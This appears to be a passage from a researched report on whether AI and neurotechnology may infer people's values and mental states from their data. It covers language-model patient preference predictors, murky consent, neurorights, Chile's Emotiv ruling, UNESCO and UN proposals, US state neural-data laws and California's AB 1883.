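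The recipient and the purpose made no detectable difference in these scenarios, even when the purpose was personalized advertising. Every recipient in the scenarios was an outsider, which may explain why the result differs from the 18-user study, where participants were much less comfortable with advertisers than with the platform. Participants in that study also made little distinction between the two kinds of outsiders, giving advertisers and outside tools the same rating for 137 of the 215 inferences. Both results fit the idea that people mainly care whether information leaves the service they chose. Participants in the scenario study may also have stopped paying attention to details after reading many similar scenarios.

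Even a clear majority in such surveys couldn't consent on Mara's behalf. The results can help a company choose defaults that fewer people will object to, but those who do object still need a way to refuse.

### Patients who cannot be asked

An unconscious patient can't consent to treatment or to an inference about what treatment they would want. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have chosen. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers*, a 2006 review by David Shalowitz and colleagues, found that relatives and other surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68 percent of the time.

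Annette Rid and David Wendler suggested predicting a patient's wishes from the preferences of people with similar characteristics. In 2024, *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, by Brian Earp and colleagues, proposed instead training a language model further on material from the individual patient, such as emails, social media posts and past medical decisions. Doctors or relatives could then ask the model what the patient would probably want.

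Inferring the patient's values is easier to justify than profiling Mara without asking. Someone has to decide about the patient's treatment, and refusing to make any inference would leave the decision to a default or to another person's values. A predictor might also relieve a relative who feels responsible for a parent's death.

One objection is that a prediction doesn't respect autonomy if it rests on facts that the patient wouldn't recognize as reasons. This objection applies more strongly to predictions based on age, sex or religion than to a language model's predictions based on the patient's own remarks about dependence and dignity. But the model also relies on patterns in other people's writing, and it may be hard to tell which source produced the answer. People's wishes can also change with illness. A healthy person who writes that they could never live with a disability may feel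 differently once they have one.

The patient might also have objected to anyone analyzing their private emails. Defenders can reply that relatives already draw on private conversations, and that most people would rather receive the treatment they want than keep their old emails unread. But assuming that this patient shares that preference is itself a guess. Asking people while they are competent would be better. For instance, when they appoint a relative to decide for them, they could also choose which writings the model may use and whether its prediction should ever outweigh the relative's view.

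Later work on simulating individuals gives some reason for caution. Even two-hour interviews didn't improve Park and colleagues' predictions of what people did with real money. Treatment decisions have far higher stakes, and old emails may contain less relevant information than an interview.

A direct test would compare the model's predictions with the choices of patients who can still speak, and with their relatives' predictions. High average accuracy wouldn't be enough. Suppose 70 percent of patients with a certain condition would refuse a ventilator. A system that always predicted refusal would be right 70 percent of the time, slightly more often than the surrogates in the review, but wrong about every patient who wanted to live on the ventilator.

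### Murky consent and separate permissions

The legal scholar Daniel Solove accepts that most consent to the use of personal data is partly fictional. In his 2024 article *Murky Consent*, he proposes that the law treat such consent as a weak and limited license rather than full permission. A company relying on it would have duties to obtain consent appropriately, meet people's reasonable expectations, act loyally toward them and avoid exposing them to unreasonable risk.

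Under this approach, Mara's acceptance of the terms might let the assistant remember her parents' town and plan around her visits, but it wouldn't let the company sell its conclusion about her priorities to an employer, even if the terms allowed it. An advantage is that the protection doesn't depend on Mara predicting what a model can infer, which people do badly. However, judges and regulators would decide what counts as loyal or reasonable, and Mara may disagree with them. Expectations of privacy can also weaken as profiling becomes common.

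Renewed consent would leave more of the decision to her, because the company would have to ask again whenever it wanted to use her data in a new way or transfer it to a new owner. This suits rare and important changes, such as the sale of Character.AI. It works badly for everyday inferences, because an assistant that asked about ten conclusions a day would interrupt her 300 times a month, and she would soon agree without reading. Monteiro and colleagues found that some participants wanted to approve each action by an outside tool, but they warn that constant requests could become unmanageable.

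One proposal is to give users separate controls for drawing, keeping and sharing an inference. Users could reject a new inference after seeing the messages it was based on. They could correct a stored inference, restrict its use or let it expire, and they could approve each recipient and purpose before it left the platform. Because people object to different things, separate controls suit them better than a single switch for memory.

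Permission to draw an inference still has to be partly general. The assistant can't ask Mara whether it may conclude that she puts family above career without having already concluded it. But it can ask in advance whether it may look for her priorities when planning her week, and which subjects it should leave alone. If it then notices a pattern, it can show her the conclusion before storing it and offer to keep it, use it only while her father is ill, or discard it. She then knows exactly what she is agreeing to, and she can see that the evidence is one budget and one message and decide that it isn't enough.

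## Neurorights and the proposed right to mental privacy

Separate permissions for drawing, keeping and sharing an inference help Mara only if the company offers them. Advocates of neurorights want the law to guarantee some protection for the brain and mind, whatever a company's terms say. Most of their proposals apply only to devices that record or alter brain activity, so they would do little to limit an assistant that draws inferences from messages.

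### Two lists of rights

In *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, Ienca and Andorno (2017) argue for four new or revised human rights. The neurobiologist Rafael Yuste and the Neurorights Foundation promote a different list of five. The table is based on the summary of that list in *Privacy and the Rise of “Neurorights” in Latin America*, by Do, Badillo and colleagues.

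| Right | What it forbids or requires | What consent changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Ienca and Andorno** | | |
| Cognitive liberty | Forbids coercive use of neurotechnology | Lifts the ban |
| Mental privacy | Forbids unauthorized collection, storage, use or deletion of brain information | Lifts the ban |
| Mental integrity | Forbids manipulating neural signals in a way that causes harm | Lifts the ban |
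| Psychological continuity | Forbids altering the neural basis of someone's identity, even without harm | Lifts the ban |
| **Neurorights Foundation** | | |
| Mental privacy | Forbids storing or selling neural data | Lifts the ban, but Yuste wants limits on sales |
| Personal identity | Forbids technology that alters a person's sense of self | The summary mentions no exception |
| Free will | Forbids manipulating decisions without the person's knowledge | Probably lifts the ban, if the person knows about the influence |
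| Fair access | Requires that everyone can get devices that enhance the mind | Nothing |
| Protection from bias | Forbids algorithms that discriminate | Nothing |

Another person's consent doesn't always lift these bans. Ienca and Andorno imagine a child whose brain implant reduces the symptoms of a disorder but changes the child's personality in a disturbing way. Parents who refused to have the implant removed might violate the child's right to psychological continuity.

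*Four ethical priorities for neurotechnologies and AI*, a 2017 comment in Nature by Yuste and coauthors, proposed keeping neural data private unless people actively chose to share it. It also proposed limiting what adults can agree to by restricting their freedom to sell this data, and compared the restriction to laws against selling organs.

Ienca and Andorno think a court could be justified in ordering a painless brain scan without a person's consent if there were good grounds to suspect that person of a serious crime. Most privacy rights have exceptions, and many countries already allow compulsory DNA tests, so they disagree with the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe's view that the skull should be "a domain of absolute privacy", even against court orders. They are unsure how compulsory scans fit with the right not to incriminate oneself. Police may take a suspect's blood but may not force the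 suspect to answer questions, and a scan that revealed memories would have something in common with both.

None of the nine rights covers values inferred from text. Ienca and Andorno want to protect information before it leaves the head "in verbal or printed format", and Mara has already typed her messages. They stop there because people can usually choose what they say or write but can't filter the signals a headset picks up. This reason is weaker for value inference, because Mara chose her words but not what a model would conclude from them. Ienca and Andorno do apply the right to psychological continuity to advertisers who flash images on a screen too briefly for viewers to notice, but that right concerns changing people's preferences, not inferring them.

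### Farahany's cognitive liberty

The idea of cognitive liberty predates both lists. *On Neurorights* traces it to work from the early 2000s, including Wrye Sententia's definition of it as freedom to control one's consciousness and "electrochemical thought process". Nita Farahany, who warned about states reading workers' reactions to political messages, defines it more broadly as the right to self-determination over one's brain and mental experiences.

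In her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany proposes to secure this right mainly by updating three existing ones: self-determination, privacy and freedom of thought. Self-determination would let people use brain devices and see their own data, or decline to do either. Privacy would come to include mental privacy, though a person could consent to share what it protects, and other people's interests could sometimes outweigh it.

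This approach could cover more than the two lists. The phrase "mental experiences" isn't limited to brain recordings, so a court could read it to include what software infers from someone's writing. But a court could also decide that a lasting priority, such as putting family first, isn't an experience.

### Chile's amendment and the Emotiv ruling

In October 2021, Chile became the first country to protect brain activity in its constitution. The amendment requires scientific and technological development to respect people's life and their physical and psychological integrity. It also requires the legislature to regulate the use of technology on people and to protect "especially" brain activity and information from it. Guido Girardi, a senator who led the campaign for the amendment, and other legislators also introduced a bill that would require consent for neurotechnology and penalize companies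 that broke the rules.

Girardi then brought the first test case. In March 2022, he received an Insight, an EEG headband made by the US company Emotiv. He created an account, accepted the company's terms twice and recorded his brain activity. Because he had the free license, he couldn't export his recordings, which Emotiv kept in its cloud. He argued that this exposed him to hacking, re-identification, surveillance and the sale of his data. He also objected that Emotiv kept brain data for research after users closed their accounts.

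Emotiv replied that Girardi had expressly consented and could have withdrawn his consent, and that the risks he listed were hypothetical. It also argued that the research data were anonymous statistics and so fell outside Chile's data protection law. Girardi lost in the Santiago appeals court in May 2023, but the Supreme Court of Chile (2023) reversed that decision on August 9.

The court cited the new amendment and several international declarations on science and human rights, but for consent it relied on an older Chilean law about research on human beings. That law requires prior, express, free and informed consent, and researchers must ask again if the terms of the study change significantly. In the court's view, Emotiv's point about anonymity didn't address whether Girardi had agreed to research in the first place. Accepting the terms as a customer didn't count, because he had to consent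 specifically to the research after being told its purpose.

The court also held that the authorities should examine such a device before anyone sells it, because it records something that was once entirely private and that only doctors measured. Chile's health authorities had told the court that the Insight needed no authorization. The customs service had said the device needed a customs certificate, and had found none. The court concluded that selling the device in these circumstances violated the constitutional rights to psychological integrity and privacy.

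The court's orders were narrower than this reasoning might suggest. It ordered Emotiv to delete Girardi's data, and the health and customs authorities to review the device and ensure that its sale and data handling followed the law. Girardi had also asked the court to make Emotiv change its privacy policy for all Chilean users and stop selling the headband until it did, but the court ordered neither. It also did not consider how much the recordings could reveal about his mind, although his complaint said that the device collected data on preferences. *Neuroderechos en Chile*, a critical study by Belisario, Villavicencio Miranda and Zúñiga Fajuri written after the ruling, still describes the neurorights bill as pending.

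The ruling's most useful idea for Mara is that agreeing to a product's terms does not mean agreeing to every later study of the data, even if the company removes the user's name. This idea has little to do with brains, so it could also apply to a company that mines old chats for research on what people value, if a court counted this as research on human beings.

### Other Latin American measures

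Chile's wording soon reappeared elsewhere. Do and colleagues report that in March 2024 Mexico's legislature was considering two constitutional amendments, one of which copied Chile's text. Brazil was considering an amendment on mental integrity and a separate bill to classify neural data as sensitive. The Brazilian state of Rio Grande do Sul had already added neurorights to its own constitution. The Latin American and Caribbean Parliament had drafted a model law that provided for an independent regulator.

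Not every proposal would restrict the technology; one Argentine bill would have let courts admit evidence from devices that infer mental activity. Costa Rica's proposal treated neural data as biometric data, like fingerprints, whereas Brazil's bill kept the two separate. The classification matters because a fingerprint mainly identifies a person, while the usual worry about brain data is that they reveal more than identity.

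### UNESCO and the UN Special Rapporteur

In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology. Farahany co-chaired the expert group that drafted it, according to Infomediu's *Ethics of neurotechnology* (2025). The Recommendation doesn't bind states, but UN News' *Mind over machine* (2025) describes it as guidance they can use as the basis for national policies.

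Under the UNESCO framework summarized in Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics*, people should be able to choose at any time whether to use neurotechnology, and their consent should be free and informed. States should also set some limits that don't depend on consent. They should prohibit marketing through neurotechnology during sleep and manipulative uses of neural data in recommender systems, which choose what people see online. They should restrict the use of neural data for "nudging", or steering people's choices.

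These limits cover both data collection and the influence that an inference makes possible. But they would not stop a recommender system from using Mara's chats in the same way. In its brochure on the Recommendation, UNESCO does express concern about data that can "be used to infer mental states". Messages might fit that description when software uses them to detect a bad mood, though it is less clear that a value counts as a mental state.

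The UN Special Rapporteur on privacy, an independent expert who reports to the Human Rights Council, had made similar proposals that January. *Foundations and principles for the regulation of neurotechnologies* (Brian Nougrères, 2025) sets out principles for a model law that countries could adapt. Companies would need prior, informed and specific consent to collect or process neural data, and people could withdraw consent at any time unless the data had been irreversibly separated from their identity. That exception may be hard to apply, since the report also says that a brain is as unmistakable as a fingerprint. A much stricter earlier proposal by Brian Nougrères would have allowed neural data to be processed only for health and certain kinds of scientific research, so companies could not have used it for advertising even with the user's consent.

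The 2025 report defines neurodata as information that neurotechnology obtains from the nervous system, which excludes chats and purchases. But its broader category of sensitive personal data includes data that reveal political leanings or religious and philosophical beliefs. An inference from Mara's messages that she is losing her faith could fall into that category without a new right over the brain. An inference that she puts family above career probably would not, unless a court considered that a philosophical belief.

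The report's recommendations, like UNESCO's guidance, are not binding on states. JURIST's *Lack of international model law for neurotechnology and neurodata raises privacy concerns* (2025) reports that Brian Nougrères was still calling for the model law in October 2025, when most countries had no legislation on neurorights.

The *Draft Guidelines on Data Protection in the context of neurosciences* (2025) from the Council of Europe, a human rights organization separate from the EU, come closest to covering text. They define mental privacy as including mental content inferred from "neural data or behavioral signals" and state that people must keep meaningful control over such information. However, the guidelines apply only to the processing of neural data, so the definition covers more than the rules do. The responsible committee was still revising the draft in June 2026 and planned to adopt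 it that November, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026).

### Freedom of thought

International law already protects the mind through freedom of thought in Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have joined it. Lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, the inner realm where people form thoughts and convictions, from the *forum externum*, the expression of those thoughts, which states may restrict for reasons such as public safety.

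Protection of the inner realm is absolute, so a state can't justify an intrusion by citing a terrorist threat or a public benefit. Consent still matters, because people can choose to reveal their thoughts, and a freely offered confession isn't an intrusion.

Whether an inference intrudes on the inner realm is less clear. The UN Human Rights Council Advisory Committee's *Impact, opportunities and challenges of neurotechnology* (2024) says that people have a right not to reveal their thoughts. It warns that even devices that can't read thoughts can support inferences about people's intentions and characteristics, and that states could punish people for intentions they never expressed. In *Freedom to Think* (2022), the human rights lawyer Susie Alegre argues that profiling people's inner lives from their online behavior also threatens freedom of thought. On this view, it shouldn't matter whether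 a government learns that someone is disloyal from a headset or from their search history.

The main argument against extending freedom of thought to cover all inference is that the right has no exceptions. Judges infer intent from what defendants did and wrote, and a detective may read a suspect's messages to find a motive. If every such inference violated freedom of thought, no warrant or public interest could justify it, and most murder trials would violate human rights. Farahany avoids this problem by defining freedom of thought narrowly and protecting most mental information through a right to mental privacy, which allows exceptions.

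Supporters of a broader reading could reply that an inference should count as a violation only when someone makes it covertly and in order to punish or manipulate. That would permit the detective's inferences but not those of a state searching for disloyal citizens. It would also make the purpose of an inference matter more than its source. The Advisory Committee doesn't settle the question. It calls freedom of thought absolute, yet says that devices capable of such inferences may be used with adequate safeguards, which is how lawyers usually treat a right with exceptions. It also observes that courts have rarely applied freedom of thought and that its scope needs clarifying.

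A broad reading would still give Mara little direct help against a company, because human rights treaties mainly bind states. Her government would have to pass a law or enforce an existing one before the company had to change anything.

### Existing rights and new ones

Many governments would rather apply the rights they already recognize. The UK government's *UN Human Rights Council 58* (2025) replied to Brian Nougrères that it was essential to focus on strengthening the application of existing human rights frameworks. The Human Rights Council took the same approach that April, when it asked the Advisory Committee for guidelines on applying existing rights to neurotechnology, according to *Guiding principles for states on human rights*.

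Ienca and Andorno accept that existing privacy law could cover data decoded from a brain, but doubt that it would protect people well enough, because someone may not know what a device is recording and so can't meaningfully consent. They also argue that current rights leave a gap on mental integrity. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights mentions mental integrity, but in their reading it treats this as a matter of mental health and does not address someone hacking a brain implant.

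The Emotiv ruling gives both sides some support. The amendment gave the court a reason to take brain data seriously, but the rule on consent came from the older research law. Chile might have reached much the same result without changing its constitution, though perhaps not in a case where the plaintiff could show only possible harm.

A related worry is "rights inflation", in which people turn everything desirable into a human right until the term loses its force. Ienca and Andorno respond with tests for new rights. Under one set, from the legal scholar Philip Alston, a new right should reflect an important value, add something to existing law, be capable of winning broad international agreement, and be precise enough to create identifiable duties. Ienca and Andorno also note that advances in genetics led to a new right not to know one's own genetic information.

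A rule against collecting brain recordings without consent does fairly well by these tests, because it is clear what the rule forbids and the interest it protects is serious. The Neurorights Foundation's right of fair access to mental augmentation does worse, because it doesn't specify who must pay for which devices. A general right against having one's values inferred would be hard to make precise, since friends and employers make such inferences every day. Its drafters would need to specify whose inferences it covers and which uses of them it forbids.

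### Singling out the brain

Susser and Cabrera object to treating brain data as a separate problem, and they respond to three common claims about such data. The first is that brain data are especially revealing, which digital advertisers also say about clicks and purchases. The second is that people can't consciously control their brain data, but this is also true of behavior, much of which is habitual. Behavior may even be harder to hide than brain activity, because people can avoid buying a brain-recording headset more easily than they can avoid leaving digital traces. The third is that nobody knows what others might later infer from brain data, which applies to any personal data once a company combines them with other records.

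Some critics of neurorights worry that separate campaigns for brain rights will weaken the effort to pass stronger privacy laws for everyone. They also note that states often report on their own compliance with human rights, and that even basic rights are poorly enforced. They would instead judge brain scans, like other information, by Nissenbaum's test of whether a flow of information undermines the setting it occurs in. For instance, if patients learn that a clinic's new check-in app sends their answers to outside companies, they may tell their doctors less.

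For value inference, the evidence so far favors Susser and Cabrera. A model inferred something about people's values from a month of their chats, while no study has correctly ranked a stranger's values from a brain scan. A law that protected only neural data would leave chats, the stronger source, unprotected.

Defenders of neurorights can answer that brain recordings might one day capture what Mara decided not to type. A decoder trained on attempted speech can already pick up some inner speech, and rules are easier to introduce before an industry depends on breaking them. A narrow law is also easier to draft, as several US states have found. These are good reasons to protect brain data early, but they don't show that inferences from other data need less protection. Some advocates now define mental privacy more widely. *Neurorights*, a 2026 article on legal reform in Brazil, includes protection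 against the "inference" of information about mental states, as well as against accessing or collecting it.

### Neural data as an organ

Yuste's comparison with organ sales influenced Chile's neurorights bill, which originally placed neural data under the country's law on organ donation and transplants. Organ law is an attractive model because it doesn't leave everything to consent. A person may give away a kidney but not sell one, so under the same rule companies couldn't pay people for their brain recordings.

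The philosopher Abel Wajnerman Paz criticizes the comparison between neural data and organs in *Is Your Neural Data Part of Your Mind?* (2021). Organs are living tissue, whereas neural data are information, so protecting the data through a right to bodily integrity misdescribes them. A kidney donor gives up the organ, but a company can copy a neural recording repeatedly without changing the person's brain. Rules on organs therefore barely cover copying, combining or reanalyzing data, which create most of the risk.

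A defender could reply that lawmakers can borrow the ban on sales without believing that data are organs. Wajnerman Paz himself argues that neural data resemble properties of the brain because they carry information unique to one person's neural makeup, whatever physical form it takes, and he doesn't conclude that they deserve only ordinary protection. His argument gives a better reason to connect the data with the mind. But if physical form doesn't matter, defenders of neurorights need to explain why what Mara cares about should have strong protection in an EEG file but not in her chat log.

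## Laws on brain data

By mid-2025, four US states (Colorado, California, Connecticut and Montana) had laws on neural data. Each state added neural data to an existing privacy law, rather than creating a new constitutional right as Chile had. In most cases, the state added it to a list of "sensitive" information that companies must handle with extra care. The additions were short, but the older laws' rules about who has to comply and what people can demand also apply to neural data.

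### What counts as neural data

Colorado's *House Bill 24-1058* (2024) defines neural data as information that is generated by measuring the activity of a person's central or peripheral nervous system and that a device can process. The central nervous system is the brain and spinal cord, and the peripheral nervous system is the nerves that connect them to the rest of the body. An EEG headband records from the central system, while some wristbands pick up peripheral signals on their way to the hand.

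*The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem* (Victory, 2025) compares this wording with that of the other three states. California also covers both systems but excludes anything "inferred from nonneural information". Montana covers both but excludes the "downstream physical effects" of neural activity, such as pupil dilation and breathing rate. Connecticut covers only the central system and does not explicitly exclude inferences.

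This boundary is hard to draw well. Typing involves signals in peripheral nerves, so a very broad definition could classify keystroke records as sensitive neural data, which Victory thinks could be unworkable. A narrow definition leaves out heart rate and breathing, which can reveal the same stress that EEG can. Stanford Law School's *What Are Neural Data?* (2024) adds that people disagree about why neural data need regulation at all, which makes it harder to decide what a definition should include.

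Colorado's law protects neural data as a type of "biological data", so it covers only data "used or intended to be used" to identify someone. This further limit may matter more than its definition of neural data. Companies rarely use brain recordings for identification, so Victory doubts that the law covers much consumer neural data. The Colorado General Assembly's *House Committee of Reference Amendment* (2024) set a looser test, requiring only that the data "could be used" for identification. *Beyond neural data* (Magee, Ienca and Farahany, 2024) reports that lobbying narrowed the law.

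A court could still read the act more broadly, because it states that biological data "includes neural data" without repeating the condition, and its opening declaration lists neural data as a separate addition to the sensitive category.

| | Colorado | California | Connecticut | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | August 2024 | January 2025 | July 2026 | October 2025 |
| Nervous system | Central and peripheral | Central and peripheral | Central only | Central and peripheral |
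| Explicit exclusion | None | Data inferred from nonneural information | None | Physical effects such as pupil dilation |
| Further condition | Use for identification, on Victory's reading | Use for inferring a person's characteristics | None | The organization sells genetic tests or handles genetic data |
| The person's choice | Consent first | Limit the use afterward | Consent first, unless the processing is reasonably necessary | Separate consents for different purposes and recipients |

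### Consent first or refusal afterward

The last row of the table follows Issar, Shugrue and Houghtlin (2026), in *State of Mind*. Montana's rules on consent are the most detailed. A company needs express consent to collect brain data and often needs it again for each new purpose and each outside recipient. This is close to giving people separate permissions for drawing, keeping and sharing an inference. But Montana put these rules into a genetic privacy law that binds only organizations that offer consumer genetic tests or handle genetic data, so a headband maker that does neither may not have to follow them. Victory suspects that the legislature carried over the old definition of who is covered by accident.

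In California, it is up to users to tell a business to use their neural data only as needed to provide what they asked for. Many people never make such a request, just as few chatbot users in the UK survey had opted out of training. But the condition that triggers California's stricter rules fits value inference unusually well. The rules apply when a company uses brain signals to work out what the user cares about, but not when it uses them only to move a cursor.

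Colorado's act relies on consent, although the legislature seems to have doubted that consent was enough. It found that collecting neural data "always involves involuntary disclosure", and that people who consent are unlikely to know how much they are sharing or what others could later decode from it. A consent requirement can still stop a company from recording someone who refuses, but it does less for someone who accepts a meditation headband without knowing what else the recordings might reveal.

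State attorneys general enforce these laws, and in California a dedicated privacy agency does too. A user who thinks a company has misused their recordings therefore depends largely on officials deciding to act.

### California's ban at work

On September 30, 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a law on workplace surveillance tools. Under the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026), an employer may not use such a tool with AI to collect employees' neural data, or to recognize or infer anyone's emotional state, even with consent. This avoids a problem that Stanford Law School's *Who Owns Digital Thoughts?* (2026) finds in UNESCO's guidance, which relies on informed consent but warns that unequal power at work may undermine it. For example, an employee may agree to wear a brain-sensing headband because they are afraid of losing shifts.

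The act sets no starting date, so it should take effect on January 1, 2027. It binds private employers and public ones, including cities and the University of California. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce it. The penalty is up to $500 per violation and may go to the employee. The act doesn't define what counts as one violation, so an employer with 200 workers in headbands could owe up to $100,000 in total if violations are counted per worker, or up to $100,000 a day if they are counted per worker per day.

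The act has two exceptions. One covers certain aviation, defense and national security work, where federal rules or contracts make the surveillance reasonably necessary. The other allows surveillance tools "to ensure safety", but its scope isn't clear. A trucking company might argue that it can record drivers' brain activity to detect fatigue, while a prosecutor might answer that the exception permits cameras and alarms but not the two things the act specifically bans.

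The ban on inferring emotions applies regardless of where the data comes from. Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, quotes Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls for the health company Kaiser Permanente. Because her voice is hoarse, she has struggled with software that scores her empathy. The software does not measure her nerves, but a score like this might still fall under the new law if a court treats empathy as an emotional state.

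Legislators had considered a much wider bill. An analysis for the California Legislature describes a version that also covered independent contractors and regulated facial recognition. GovBuddy's summary still describes an earlier text that included a ban on inferring religious beliefs. That ban would have directly limited value inference, but it isn't in the law Newsom signed.

### An employer's headband

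Suppose Mara's employer asks her to wear an EEG headband at her desk. After three weeks, the software shows that her attention drops during work and rises when her father writes, and it infers that she cares little for the job, when she might just be worried about him. 虎嗅网's Chinese-language article *科技巨头想收割你的大脑* (2026) reports that headbands from Emotiv, BrainCo and others have already monitored workers' attention.

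In three of the four states, these laws probably don't protect Mara. The privacy acts in Colorado and Connecticut don't count people acting as employees as consumers. Montana's rules apply to her employer only if it sells genetic tests or handles genetic data. California's consumer privacy law covers employees but exempts smaller businesses. From January, AB 1883 will also forbid her employer from collecting the recordings, regardless of what it infers from them.

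The definitions matter more if Mara buys the device herself and its maker draws the same conclusion. The table shows whether the data behind that conclusion would count as neural data, leaving aside Colorado's identification condition and Montana's link to genetic data.

| Source of the conclusion | Colorado | California | Connecticut | Montana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headband that records brain activity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
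| Wristband that records nerve signals | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Camera that measures her pupils | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | No |
| Her messages | No | No | No | No |

If the sensor is on her wrist instead of her head, Connecticut's law doesn't cover the data. If a camera replaces the sensor, probably none of the four laws does, even if the software reaches the same conclusion about her with the same confidence. The law then restricts one way of learning that she cares little for the job, but the maker can still try to infer it another way.

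Even with the headband, the conclusion may not be neural data. California's definition excludes what a company infers from nonneural information, and this conclusion comes from Mara's brain activity, so the exclusion shouldn't apply. But the software also relied on what it learned from other people's recordings. The maker could argue that measuring Mara's nervous system generated only the recording, and that its model generated the sentence about her job. If a court agreed, her rights over the recording might not extend to the sentence. A definition that expressly included inferences from neural data would settle this.

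AB 1883 leaves the same gap in the workplace. If Mara's employer reaches its conclusion by analyzing her emails with software, it collects no neural data, so only the ban on inferring emotions could apply. An employer might avoid that ban by having the software report that she "cares little for the job", which is closer to a value, instead of that she is "bored", which is an emotional state.

### Federal law and other states

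Congress has not passed a law on neural data. Federal health privacy rules cover healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors. Issar and colleagues point out that many companies deliberately present their devices as wellness or productivity tools, which keeps them outside these rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. If a headband maker profiled its users after promising not to, the FTC could treat this as deception. But Antonopoulos notes in *Neural data as the newest frontier in data privacy* that these tests apply case by case. The FTC also has less basis for a deception claim against a company whose privacy policy promises little.

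In September 2025, Senators Chuck Schumer, Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey proposed the Management of Individuals' Neural Data Act, or MIND Act. It would direct the FTC to spend a year studying neural data, identify gaps in existing law and recommend a framework, but it would not regulate companies directly. The bill was still a proposal in February 2026, and it will lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027 unless the current one passes it.

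Issar and colleagues also list bills pending that February in Alabama, Illinois, Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont. All would require consent, and several would ban selling neural data or using it for targeted marketing. Minnesota's bill and one of Vermont's address "consciousness bypass", in which a device influences someone's decisions without their awareness. Both would forbid this without specific informed consent. A company could not obtain that consent through the bypass itself, for example by using a device to make Mara more agreeable before asking her permission.

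### What companies reserve the right to do

In 2024, the Neurorights Foundation published a review of 30 companies that sell neurotechnology to consumers. According to 虎嗅网, all but one had unrestricted access to users' brain data, two-thirds could share the data with third parties, and two had sold data. Magee and colleagues summarize the review slightly differently, reporting that all 30 companies kept broad rights over the data they collected. A privacy policy that permits sharing leaves users little ground to object if the company shares their data, though it doesn't prove that the company has shared any.

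Magee and colleagues then reviewed the privacy policies of 17 brands, including makers of virtual reality headsets and fitness trackers. HTC, a headset maker, listed "to understand you and your preferences" among its purposes. They think someone could read this as permission to decode mental states from users' data. Only Apple stated that it encrypted biometric data so that its own employees couldn't read it, and only Magic Leap guaranteed that its headset processed such data on the device and never sent it to the company.

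A promise not to sell data also protects users less than they might expect. Meta, Microsoft and the fitness company WHOOP all made this promise but reserved the right to use personal data to target advertising. As with ChatGPT's ads, an advertiser could benefit from a conclusion about Mara without seeing it.

Newer evidence comes from an October 2026 paper by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, although the paper is not an audit. LaCasse, in *New OECD report examines neural data governance issues*, reports that 16 neurotechnology firms from six countries took part in the underlying study. The firms generally treated "inferred data", such as an AI model's conclusions about someone's emotions, as a separate category, which suggests that a law could do the same. Jared Genser, a lawyer for the Neurorights Foundation, was struck that the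 firms had dealt with medical device regulators but almost none reported contact with data protection authorities. Firms that volunteer for such a study may be more careful than others, so contact with these authorities could be even rarer across the industry.

### Other routes to the mind

Daniel Solove, who proposed treating most consent as murky, argues in *Rethinking Privacy of the Mind* (2026) that laws on neural data are necessary but can't protect the privacy of the mind. One reason is that many definitions of neural data are too narrow because they cover only the central nervous system, though among the four state laws this is true only of Connecticut's. The other reason, which applies to all four laws, is that AI can learn a great deal about people's mental activity from data that have nothing to do with neurons.

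A companion essay, *The AI Inference Problem in Privacy Law* (Solove, 2026), extends the argument to privacy law in general. It points out that people receive a notice about the data they share, but the notice can't cover everything a model later infers. Many laws also give stricter protection to a list of sensitive data, but deciding what belongs on the list becomes nearly impossible if a model can derive sensitive facts from ordinary ones. Mara's train tickets and budget aren't sensitive on their own, but together they support a conclusion about what she would give up for her family.

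In *The brain is overrated, part 2*, the neuroscientists Cohen and Halassa (2026) argue that most consumer devices aim to measure the mind, and that an everyday wearable can often do this better through the body than through the brain. They note that after decades of expensive research, psychiatrists still have no brain scan for depression or schizophrenia and diagnose patients by interviewing them. If Cohen and Halassa are right, companies may lose little by dropping the EEG sensor and keeping the heart rate monitor.

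### Cognitive biometrics

Magee, Ienca and Farahany want lawmakers to replace the category of neural data with a wider one, "cognitive biometrics". It covers neural data and other physiological and behavioral data that someone can use to infer mental states. They divide these states into cognitive, affective and conative, which roughly means thinking, feeling, and wanting or intending. Heart rate, eye movements and facial expressions could all count as cognitive biometrics.

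Under this proposal, the stricter rules would apply whether the device measured Mara's brain, nerves or pupils. They would still apply after a company removed her name from the data. Most privacy laws stop applying at that point, and nine of the brands in their review said they shared anonymous or aggregate data. Magee and colleagues argue that companies can still draw sensitive inferences from such data, especially when they combine it with other records.

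It is less clear whether the category would include her messages. Their definition mentions behavioral data, and they list social media interactions among the sources that can reveal mental states. But they build the category around biosensors, devices that monitor the body. Excluding text would leave out the best current source of evidence about people's values. But if the category includes text, it covers nearly everything people do online, and companies would need extra permission to run an ordinary email service. The word "states" might also exclude lasting values, as it might in UNESCO's guidance.

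### Rules based on use

Another response is to regulate what people do with the data. In The Transmitter's *Govern neurodata by how it’s used, not where it’s from* (2026), José M. Muñoz, who contributed to a brief on Girardi's side in the Emotiv case, argues that this would protect people without freezing research. Differing state definitions make it harder for basic researchers to collect and share recordings. A rule on use could let a laboratory study attention with EEG data while barring an employer from using the same data to decide whom to promote. The World Economic Forum (2025) similarly wants regulators to protect people from harmful inferences about their mental and health states "regardless of the data source".

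For Mara, a rule against basing promotions on inferred commitment would cover the headband, the camera and the emails, while still letting her use a headband for meditation. But someone has to discover the forbidden use, which is harder than noticing a headband. Rules on use also let companies accumulate recordings, which could later be sold with the company, stolen by hackers or analyzed with a better decoder.

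The OECD's analysts favor rules that fit the context and risk of each application. They told LaCasse that a single approach for all neural data was unlikely to work, because companies collect and use the data in different ways. Their paper also recommends clearer rules on how to classify neural data and which company is responsible when several handle the data. The UK's data protection regulator is working on similar questions and plans to consult the public on guidance in early 2027.

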